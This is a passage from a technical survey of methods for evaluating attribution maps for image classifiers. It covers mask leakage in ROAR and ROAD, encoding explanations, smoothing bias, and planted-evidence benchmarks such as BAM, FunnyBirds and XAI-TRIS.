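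Rong, Leemann and colleagues use this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to introduce mask leakage, where the shape or position of the removed area reveals the class. Retraining makes this leakage possible because the new network is trained on thousands of images with holes and can learn which shapes go with which classes.

Cai and colleagues prefer the version of the test in which the tester keeps the highest-scored pixels and removes the rest. High accuracy then counts as a good result, so mask leakage has the opposite effect and raises a map's score. A map could get a perfect score by marking the bottom of the image for one class and the top for the other, whatever the photograph shows.

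### Separating the picture from the mask

Rong and colleagues measure the leak with mutual information. For two equally common classes, half a bit of information about the class allows the best possible classifier an accuracy of between 75 and 89 per cent. Less information therefore almost always means lower accuracy, and the information left in the edited image can stand in for the result of the test. They split it into three terms:

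$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ is the image after filling. The first term on the right, the feature information, is what the filled image reveals about the class to someone who already knows the mask. A removal test should measure only this term. The second term, the mask information, is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third, the mitigator, is what the mask adds for someone who has seen the filled image. If the holes are plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

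In the left-or-right example, the class is worth one bit. If the map removes the whole object and the background is uninformative, the terms are:

| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Left in the edited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible grey hole | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfectly hidden hole | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mask is equally informative in both rows. But when the hole is hidden, the new network can't detect the mask, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent and the good map correctly receives a good score.

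Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone to measure how much information about the class they carry. Each mask showed which pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph an explanation method had ranked highest, but none of the colours. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images and 10 per cent for guessing. They also trained a small network to find the filled pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour.

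So a retrained network could get most of its accuracy from the masks. The experiment doesn't show how much it does get from them, because the remaining pixels also contain evidence. High accuracy from the masks also doesn't mean that the maps are bad. If a classifier relies on outlines, a faithful map of it would produce a mask that follows the outline of a horse, and that mask would reveal the class.

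In the tests of F-Fidelity, ROAR unexpectedly gave noisier Grad-CAM maps better scores on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues suspect that mask leakage was the cause, possibly along with incomplete training of the networks. Noise breaks up the shape of the removed area, so a noisy mask probably reveals less about the class, and accuracy falls further.

### Explanations that encode the answer

Some explanation methods learn to exploit this kind of leak. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few pixels of an image, and a predictor predicts the class from those pixels alone. The selector is supposed to learn which pixels matter, but it can also classify the image on its own and signal the class to the predictor through its choice of pixels.

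One such method, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the position of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to identify one of ten digits. For example, the selector could pick one corner for every 3 and another for every 7, and the predictor would learn which digit each position stands for. ROAR can't expose this, because its retrained network would learn the same association.

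Jethani and colleagues' remedy, EVAL-X, scores the selected pixels with a separate network trained on images in which each pixel had an even chance of being hidden. These random masks are unrelated to the class, so the network can't learn to infer the class from a mask's shape. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0 to 11.4 per cent. The accuracy of REAL-X, which they designed to avoid encoding, fell only from 93.8 to 86.7 per cent. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent.

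Training images for EVAL-X keep about 392 pixels on average, so an image with one visible pixel is unfamiliar to the network, which could also explain the figure of 11.4 per cent. But one pixel of a digit can't contain enough evidence to justify 96 per cent accuracy, so the conclusion about L2X still holds.

A selector can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. In one artificial dataset, the sign of the eleventh number in each input determined whether the class depended on the first two numbers or on the next four. A selector can use the sign to pick the right group without selecting the eleventh number, and the predictor can infer the sign from the group. L2X selected the eleventh number in only 24 per cent of cases, although it was always relevant, while REAL-X selected it every time.

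Training on random masks doesn't prevent every leak. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that maps made for a particular class can leak that class by hiding the evidence against it. Suppose every photograph has one patch that suggests a cat and one that suggests a dog, and the two classes are equally likely given the whole photograph. If the tester makes each map for the true class, the cat patch ranks first in photographs of cats and the dog patch in photographs of dogs. A network that sees only the top patch is then always right, though it could only guess from the whole photograph. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM all make maps for a chosen class.

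Making the map for the predicted class avoids leaking the true class, because the map then depends only on the image. But it can make the prediction look more certain than it is. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.52 for the full image, it might give 0.8 when shown only the pixels that support "cat".

Researchers studying text classifiers have found another way to evade detection by EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that explains film-review ratings by selecting words statistically associated with the predicted label, without examining how the classifier reached its prediction. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7 per cent, too high for the test to flag the explanations as encoded.

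Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding by the extra predictive power that comes from which pixels are selected rather than from their values. They prove that ROAR and EVAL-X do not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it, and propose STRIPE-X, a score that does.

### ROAD

Rong and colleagues try to hide the mask. Ideally, the filled-in pixels would be indistinguishable from the original ones, so the edited image would reveal no more about the mask than the class already does. A constant colour is about as far from this ideal as possible. Inpainting comes closer but requires a generative model.

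Their alternative, noisy linear imputation, computes each removed pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q\in D(p)} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q\in G(p)} x_q$$

Here $p$ is the removed pixel, $D(p)$ is the set of its four direct neighbours, and $G(p)$ is the set of its four diagonal ones. Direct neighbours get twice the weight of diagonal ones, and the eight weights add up to 1. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.5. This works because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. On CIFAR-10, a pixel's correlation is 0.89 with its direct neighbours and 0.82 with its diagonal ones.

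When two neighbouring pixels are both missing, each appears in the other's equation. Suppose the known neighbours contribute 0.5 to pixel $a$ and 0.4 to pixel $b$. Then

$$a = 0.5 + \tfrac{b}{6}, \qquad b = 0.4 + \tfrac{a}{6}$$

which gives $a \approx 0.58$ and $b \approx 0.50$. A large hole produces thousands of linked equations, but each has at most nine unknowns, so a computer can solve them quickly. Finally, the method adds a little random noise to each filled pixel. Without it, a network could spot the filled pixels by checking whether they equal the weighted mean of their neighbours. With this fill, the network that searched for filled pixels made far more mistakes.

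ROAD (Remove and Debias) uses this fill and scores the edited images with the original classifier. Rong and colleagues justify skipping the retraining by comparing the rankings of eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 with and without retraining. For a constant fill, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.09 when the least relevant were removed first. For the neighbour fill, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.94. Testing one explanation method took 3,903 seconds with ROAR and 33 seconds with ROAD. ROAD is faster entirely because it skips the retraining, since a constant fill without retraining took 18 seconds.

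They also checked whether the two removal orders ranked the methods alike. The table shows the rank correlations, including those for fills from a generative model:

| Images | Fill | With retraining | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Constant colour | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neighbours | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| Food-101 | Constant colour | −0.26 | 0.32 |
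| Food-101 | Neighbours | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Food-101 | Generated | 0.32 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, with a constant fill and retraining, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked last among the method's four variants when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Mask leakage would produce this pattern, because it hurts a map's score in the first case and helps it in the second. With the neighbour fill, the smoothed version ranked first in both orders.

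Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may cause a large part of the disagreement, but some of the results don't fit this. Agreement on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.01 to 0.58 without retraining, almost as much as with it, even though a network that isn't retrained can't learn which holes go with which classes. Less distribution shift is a more likely reason for that rise. The generated fill hid the mask best but produced less agreement than the neighbour fill on CIFAR-10. This may be because it added new patterns to a dog's body and left artifacts when most of the image was missing.

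On Food-101, which has larger photographs, the neighbour fill improved agreement only with retraining. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. The methods' curves were often very close together on these images, so small differences could change their order. Still, the result gives little reason to expect ROAD to be consistent on large photographs. Solving the equations across a wide hole also produces a smooth, featureless patch whose outline a network could probably still recognise.

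Agreement between the two orders is only indirect evidence that a test is right, because both orders could share a bias. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

### Smoothing a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. They took finished maps and blurred them slightly, without using the image or the classifier. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, this can't add information about the classifier:

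$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

$A$ is the original map, $\tilde{A}$ is the blurred one, $X$ is the image, and $Z$ stands for the classifier and the explanation method. If a test measured only how much a map reveals about the classifier, blurring the map should never improve its score.

They give a two-pixel example in which the score improves anyway. Each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class is the value of the first pixel. The map is (2, 1) or (1, 2), also with equal probability, depending on the classifier and the explanation method. The tester removes the pixel with the higher score and retrains. The new network is right 50 per cent of the time if the first pixel was removed and always right if the second was, so its average accuracy is 75 per cent.

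We can replace both scores with their sum and then subtract a tiny amount from the second. The sum is 3 in either case, so the new map is always the same and contains no information about the classifier. It always ranks the first pixel higher, so accuracy after retraining falls to 50 per cent, which counts as an improvement under ROAR.

The trick works only because it happens to put the informative pixel first. Subtracting the tiny amount from the first score instead would raise accuracy to 100 per cent. The example shows that a map can lose all its information about the classifier and still do better on the test, but not that this is common.

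To find out how common it is, Song and colleagues processed nine kinds of map, some of them controls, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographed house numbers and a set of bird photographs called CUB-200. They removed 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the pixels, which gave 81 comparisons. Gaussian smoothing improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby improved ROAR in 74 and ROAD in 76. Some of these improvements were small. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are so coarse that a little smoothing hardly changes them.

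This doesn't prove that the tests are biased, because a map can become more accurate without gaining information. For example, reversing the signs of a good map ruins its ranking of the pixels but loses no information. Reversing them again restores the ranking without adding information, and a sensible test should give the restored map a better score. Smoothing could likewise make a gradient map more accurate by averaging away its noise.

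A comparison of two random controls is more convincing, because neither contains anything to restore. On CUB-200, Song and colleagues removed either randomly scattered pixels or one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area, and then retrained. The accuracies were:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
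| One rectangle | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

With 90 per cent of the image removed, the rectangle looks like an excellent explanation, although it does not depend on the classifier. Scattered removal leaves pixels from every part of the bird, and a new network can use these to infer much of what is missing. A rectangle removes whole parts, and one that covers 90 per cent of the image must cover the centre, where photographers usually put the bird.

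Song and colleagues used total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values, to measure how fragmented each mask was. In a row of six pixels, the masks 1 1 1 0 0 0 and 1 0 1 0 1 0 remove the same number of pixels, but the first changes value once and the second five times. Across the unprocessed methods, a linear fit on total variation explained 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Smoother masks scored better. Methods that make smooth maps could also be more faithful, but the relationship is so close that ROAR's ranking adds little to what the smoothness of the masks already predicts.

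### Comparing coarse and fine maps

The pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highest form solid regions, while those that a gradient map ranks highest are scattered. If Grad-CAM scores better under ROAR, the shape of the removed area may be the reason. ROAD probably adds to this advantage because it fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, which can restore an isolated pixel almost perfectly but not the inside of a large region.

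Fine maps may have the advantage when the tester uses a constant fill and doesn't retrain, as Cohen and colleagues suspected of SmoothGrad. When Rong and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of pixels that smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked highest, their original classifier's accuracy fell to 44 per cent with a constant fill, but only to 68 per cent with the neighbour fill. Both tests removed the same pixels, so the 24-point difference came from the fill. A coarse map could therefore lose to a fine one on an ordinary deletion curve and beat it on ROAR without either result being strong evidence about faithfulness. Mask leakage can also cancel some of the coarse map's advantage on ROAR, because a solid hole with a recognisable shape can raise accuracy after retraining.

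Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside the score. This reveals a possible bias but doesn't correct it. A tester can also average every map over the same patches before removing anything, so that all the methods remove pieces of the same size. For a 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map, that means averaging a gradient map over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. The comparison then shows which method finds the right regions, but it no longer tests whether the finer map ranks the pixels within them correctly. Patches of equal size can still form one solid area or many scattered ones, so each method also needs a random control with similarly shaped masks.

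New methods that promise cleaner maps need this kind of control most. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) change the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the reference image to the photograph, so that broad structures appear before fine detail. They report less noise and better scores, and use several kinds of test, including one designed to account for leakage. They acknowledge that the mathematical argument for their path doesn't make the maps faithful. Blurring ordinary Integrated Gradients maps until their masks have the same total variation as the new method's would show how much of the improvement comes from smoothness alone.

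## Images with planted evidence

A network trained to detect cancer in X-rays might learn to rely on a timestamp that a cancer centre prints on its images, like the small cross in the earlier tumour example. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that a developer who suspected this could compare images with and without the timestamp and wouldn't need an explanation map. Maps are supposed to reveal cues that nobody suspects, but nobody can check a map against a cue they don't know about. An experimenter can instead plant a cue and see whether the map highlights it.

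A test with planted evidence works only if the classifier uses the planted cue and nothing else. If the classifier also uses other evidence, the test counts a map as wrong for correctly marking that evidence. The designs below differ mainly in how they try to meet this condition.

### Objects pasted on scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects out of one collection of photographs and pasted them on scenes from another. Their benchmark, BAM, has ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images of every combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Then they checked what each network needed (accuracy in per cent):

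| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene without object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10 per cent accuracy, so each network fails without its own evidence and doesn't need the other's. The scene network may still give the objects some weight, so Yang and Kim assume only that an object matters more to the object network than to the scene network.

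Their first score is the object network's average map value on the object minus the scene network's. An edge detector scores zero because it draws the same map for both networks. The second score uses only the scene network and measures how often a region gets a lower value with the pasted object than with the original scenery. For the third, they adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene left the network's logits almost unchanged. They then counted how often the region's average map value changed by less than 10 per cent.

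Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. The plain gradient did well on the second and third but poorly on the first. Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks. On the third score, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient gave the dog much higher values in over 80 per cent of the images. Integrated Gradients is vulnerable here because it multiplies by pixel values, and the dog is clearly visible. However, unchanged logits don't prove that the network ignores the dog, since the effects of its parts could cancel out. A map with the same value everywhere would also get a perfect third score.

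Yang and Kim also trained scene networks on images where a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in a varying number of other scene classes. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, its presence identified that class perfectly. Yet removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests only from 97 to 78 per cent, so the network did not depend on the dog for most of them and could still recognise them from the scenery.

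### Making the cue necessary

Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in a benchmark by Adebayo and colleagues (2020), where dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. A correct map was supposed to mark only the background, but a network trained on these images could classify them accurately from the background alone, the animal alone, or both.

They solve this by making the other evidence useless. In a two-class dataset, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. If $r$ is 0.5, the labels are random, and nothing in the original photograph helps to predict them. Any classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of 50 per cent. Its chance of reaching 95 per cent on 200 test photographs is below $10^{-43}$, so a network with that accuracy must be using the cue.

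Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species. The cue was a watermark, or a change in the blur, brightness, hue or noise of part of the image. They added it to one class only, and 70 of the networks passed 95 per cent accuracy. For these, they measured the share of a map's total score that fell in the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

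where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. They expected a share close to 1. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69 per cent of the score in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, where a completely even map would put 40 per cent. None of the five methods came close to 1 consistently.

A missing cue can also be evidence. If only one class has a watermark, the network can recognise the other by the watermark's absence, so a correct map may highlight an empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a cue could have been, in the images of both classes. The maps were generally better at locating a watermark that was present than one that was missing. LIME, for example, can grey out a watermark but can't add one.

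They also give the birds some of the credit. If $r$ is 0.8, the cue alone allows perfect accuracy, and the rest of the photograph allows at most 80 per cent. The cue adds 0.5 to the accuracy if it joins first and at least 0.2 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is therefore at least 0.35 out of a total gain of 0.5, or 70 per cent. In general, its share should be at least $1.5 - r$. As $r$ rose, SHAP's score for the cue fell clearly when the cue was a watermark, but not for the other cues. The minimum share is a looser standard, because the calculation divides accuracy over many images, while a map explains one output.

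The target of 1 is also more convincing for some cues than for others. A network could detect that one part of a photograph has been brightened by comparing that part with the rest, which shows how bright the scene was originally. The rest of the photograph would then be a suppressor variable, and a faithful map would mark it. A watermark is a safer cue because the network can recognise it without that comparison.

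An experimenter can plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in an otherwise ordinary classifier by stamping a pattern on some of the training photographs and changing their labels to a target class. The network learns the normal classes, but also learns to predict the target class when it detects the pattern. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* uses these triggers as ground truth for attributions. An experimenter can check that the backdoor works on each photograph by adding the trigger. If the prediction switches to the target class, the trigger caused the switch, although other pixels may still affect the score. Attackers have also developed invisible triggers that vary from image to image, so a backdoor test doesn't have to use an obvious stamp.

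### Networks with disconnected inputs

Instead of changing the data, an experimenter can rewire the network so that some pixels can't affect the output. This idea grew out of the grid pointing game of Böhle and colleagues, which arranges photographs of different classes in a grid. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive score that a map for one class gives to pixel $p$, the result for that class's cell $x_i$ is

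$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_j\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}$$

which is 1 if all the positive scores fall in the right cell. An even map scores 0.25 on a 2-by-2 grid.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) show in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that a map can get a low result without being wrong. One of their grids contained two kinds of dog. Because the network processes the whole grid, features of one dog can raise the network's score for the other, so a map that highlights both may be correct.

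Their stricter test, DiFull, runs each cell through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classification layer, so any score outside the right cell is certainly wrong. They put the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight everything resembling that class. A milder version, DiPart, allows some influence across the borders between cells and gave very similar results.

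Rao and colleagues made 2,000 maps per method on two networks. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on DiFull, but this was nearly guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, even though only one was connected, because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid. A filter that matters for one dog therefore also highlights the other.

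The results were very different on the original grid game. At the pixel level, gradient methods placed positive scores outside the right cell almost as often as inside it, while Grad-CAM did well. But Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, which is an easier task. When Rao and colleagues applied the methods at the same late layer, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM. Heavily blurring the pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients also put it ahead of Grad-CAM on VGG11, probably because positive and negative noise cancelled out. The blurred map shows the right region but no longer ranks individual pixels.

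DiFull guarantees only that pixels outside the correct cell can't matter. A map that filled that cell evenly would score 1, whatever the photograph showed. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't judge the scores within a cell.

### Rendered scenes

Computer-generated images allow more precise tests, because the program that draws a scene can record which pixels belong to each object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses rendered scenes with questions about the objects in them. If a question is about the colour of a small cube, the map should highlight the cube. A question about a different object changes the correct map but not the picture. The paper compares ten explanation methods, and some of its findings contradict earlier comparisons. However, the question determines only which object the network needs,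 not which of the object's pixels, because one face of a cube is enough to show its colour.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure what the network uses instead of assuming it. They created 50 bird species by picking at random from the 2,592 possible combinations of 4 beak, 3 eye, 4 foot, 9 tail and 6 wing designs. A program draws each bird with a random viewpoint, lighting and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

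To remove a part, such as a bird's tail, the program draws the scene again without it. The background shows where the tail was, leaving no hole to fill. A bird without a tail could still be unfamiliar to the network, so Hesse and colleagues removed between zero and five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. If the remaining parts fitted several species, they counted all of those species as correct, with equal probability.

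They also checked for evidence other than the five parts. Networks did no better than chance when a bird had lost all five, so the background doesn't reveal the species. For most networks, removing any one background object almost never lowered the logit by 5 per cent or more.

To compare a map with the measured effects, Hesse and colleagues add up the map's scores within each part. A part counts as highlighted if its share of the map's total exceeds a threshold, which they choose for each method to best balance missing parts against highlighting too many. They then calculate three metrics from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

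Completeness combines four checks. The first compares the highlighted parts with each set of parts that is enough to identify the species, and uses the best match. If no other species has the same beak and wings, for example, those two parts form such a set, and a map that highlights the beak but not the wings gets 0.5 for it. The second check keeps only the highlighted parts, which should leave the prediction unchanged, and the third removes them, which should change it. The fourth gives a lower result to a map that highlights parts or background objects whose removal barely affects the logit. Completeness is the average of the fourth result and the mean of the first three. For Grad-CAM on VGG16, the four results were 0.94, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.87, so completeness was 0.91.

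Correctness measures how well the map's scores rank the parts by how much the logit drops when each part is removed separately. It equals $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the scores and the drops, so 0.5 means no relationship.

Contrastivity tests whether a map depends on the class it explains. Hesse and colleagues choose two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the image, with no part in common between the pairs, and make a map for each species. Each species' shared parts should score higher in its own map than in the other species' map. Random maps would score 0.5 on average. They exclude images where removing the parts shows that the network itself doesn't use them to distinguish the two species.

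### What FunnyBirds found

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. These are some of the results:

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
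| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| BagNet | Built-in map | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The best method depends on the network. Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than any other method on VGG16 but well below Integrated Gradients on the other two networks, and on the transformer its contrastivity was no better than chance. BagNet had the highest mean, probably for the same reason it did well on the in-domain single-deletion score.

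Ignoring the signs of Integrated Gradients scores slightly raised completeness on all three networks but lowered contrastivity, from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. Negative scores seem to help show which parts count against a species.

LIME's mean score of about 0.3 is misleading because it averages a completeness score between 0.86 and 0.91 with two zeros. Hesse and colleagues gave LIME those zeros after treating its maps as a simple division into important and unimportant pixels.

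Most methods were weakest on correctness. On ResNet-50, the general-purpose methods scored between 0.53 and 0.59, equivalent to correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods can't rank the parts reliably, or that one number per part is too simple a description of the network. The design of the birds may also contribute. A bird without its tail still matches only one species in roughly six cases out of seven, and removing any other part creates even less confusion. Since the correct answer rarely changes when one part is missing, training does little to make the drops in the logit large or regular, and five small drops are hard to rank even with a faithful map.

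The results are fairly stable. Training the networks a second time changed the mean score by at most 0.039, and using 2,500 test images instead of 500 changed it by at most 0.009.

### Birds as silhouettes

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended FunnyBirds to white silhouettes on black, time series and tables. Without colour, some species looked identical, so the researchers kept 47 of them. A ResNet50 reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89. They argue that this is accurate enough, because the test measures what the network uses even when it is wrong.

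They compared six methods using several measures, including the overlap between the map and the measured importance, and the AUC, which reflects how well the map ranks important pixels above randomly chosen ones. Higher is better for both, and a random map has an AUC of about 0.5.

| Method | Overlap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
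| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference image back through the network, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling. LIME came last on overlap and first on AUC. LIME and KernelSHAP both divided the image into superpixels before computing their scores, which makes it easy to separate a white bird from a black background. Their high AUCs may therefore show only that they found the bird. The overlap scores vary so much between images (the standard deviation for Integrated Gradients is 0.430) that they are weak evidence of which method is better.

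The silhouettes also lack one advantage of the original design, in which the program would draw a head without eyes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead remove a part by setting its pixels to black, which would leave holes in the white head where the eyes were.

Their test on tables shows that a measured answer also depends on how importance is defined. They defined a number's importance as the change in the output when that number falls by one of 100 small steps, which is almost the same as the gradient. This definition favors the gradient method, which scored 0.980 on overlap, compared with 0.642 for Integrated Gradients.

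### Shapes on busy backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues use planted evidence to test the measures that people apply to ordinary photographs. They drew circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They randomised the colour, size, angle and position of each shape. All six classes shared the same set of backgrounds, but the training and test images had different backgrounds. Their four networks were right about 99 per cent of the time.

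They made maps with ten explanation methods and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each map matched the outline of the shape. They then calculated how well the scores from each common measure agreed with these similarities and, separately, with the mean FunnyBirds score. ARCC agreed best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds, while Average Drop agreed least on both.

The poor result for Average Drop is the most convincing, because it appears on both datasets and fits the measure's known tendency to give good scores to maps that highlight everything.

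The accuracy of 99 per cent shows that the networks used the shapes, since the backgrounds contain no information about the class. It doesn't show which pixels of a shape they used. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner. If a shape has 100 pixels and the network uses 25, a map of exactly those 25 has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the full shape, while a map that fills in the whole shape gets 1, so the less faithful map scores higher. Pixels that aren't part of the shape can also help a network tell an empty circle from a filled one, because the background shows through the middle of the empty circle.

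FunnyBirds reduces this problem by measuring the effect of each bird part, although it doesn't show which pixels within a wing matter. The agreement between the results on the two datasets is therefore more informative than either result alone.

### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks themselves, so they don't have to guess what the networks have learned. Each network performs one known operation on a table of numbers, such as a weighted sum or a logical OR, which makes errors easy to trace. In one test, DeepLIFT gave large scores to inputs that couldn't affect the network's answer, with an average error of 62.9. The cause was a mistake in how a popular software library implemented DeepLIFT, and the error fell to zero after Lee and colleagues corrected it.

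Their image tests use trained networks instead. The images show shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, either in balanced combinations or with certain objects appearing more often on certain backgrounds. They measured the share of the map's score that fell on the object:

| Method | Convolutional network, balanced | Convolutional network, unbalanced | Vision transformer, balanced | Vision transformer, unbalanced |
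|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.944 | 0.522 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Gradient times input | 0.955 | 0.497 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.949 | 0.531 | 0.675 | 0.491 |

The convolutional network's maps shifted towards the background when the background became useful, as they should. The transformer's lower share on balanced images is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers are less inclined to concentrate on local detail. But the transformer's accuracy on these images was only 82 per cent, so it may really have been using the background, even though this didn't help. The maps could also be wrong, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

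### Tasks with suppressor variables

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) plants a cue among pixels that help the classifier but contain no evidence themselves. The classifier must distinguish tetrominoes, the four-square shapes used in Tetris, on noisy backgrounds. A linear model can solve one of the four tasks, while the other three need a non-linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses 40,000 of these images, each 64 by 64 pixels, along with brain scans that have artificial lesions.

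In one version, the experimenters smooth the noise, so neighbouring pixels share some of it. A background pixel beside the tetromino then contains some of the same noise as the tetromino, which a network can subtract to make the shape clearer. The benchmark still counts a high score on that background pixel as a mistake.

This answer describes the data, not the network, so a method that faithfully reports the network's use of suppressors would score badly on XAI-TRIS but well on a test that measures the effect of removing them. XAI-TRIS is useful for testing whether a method finds pixels associated with the class, but a poor score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful.

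### Whether the results carry over to photographs

Planted evidence such as a watermark or a tetromino occupies one place and has a clear border, whereas the evidence in a photograph may be spread over fur, posture, lighting and surroundings, and the parts may interact. Yang and Kim accept that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct maps of real images, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Their argument is reasonable when the test checks something the user needs, such as whether a map changes with the classifier, but less convincing when the failure depends on the size of the cue. For example, Grad-CAM may miss a bird's eye because its grid is too coarse, yet still find a dog that fills half the picture.

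Hesse and colleagues write that their findings seem to translate well to real data because they agree with other published results. None of the studies above directly tests whether the ranking of methods on planted evidence predicts their ranking on ordinary photographs. That test would require a trustworthy ranking for the photographs, and researchers use planted evidence because they don't have one.

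A rough comparison is possible, because the creators of FunnyBirds later developed the in-domain single-deletion score, which also removes one piece at a time. On ResNet-50, the rank correlations were:

| Method | FunnyBirds parts | ImageNet patches |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.131 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 0.236 |

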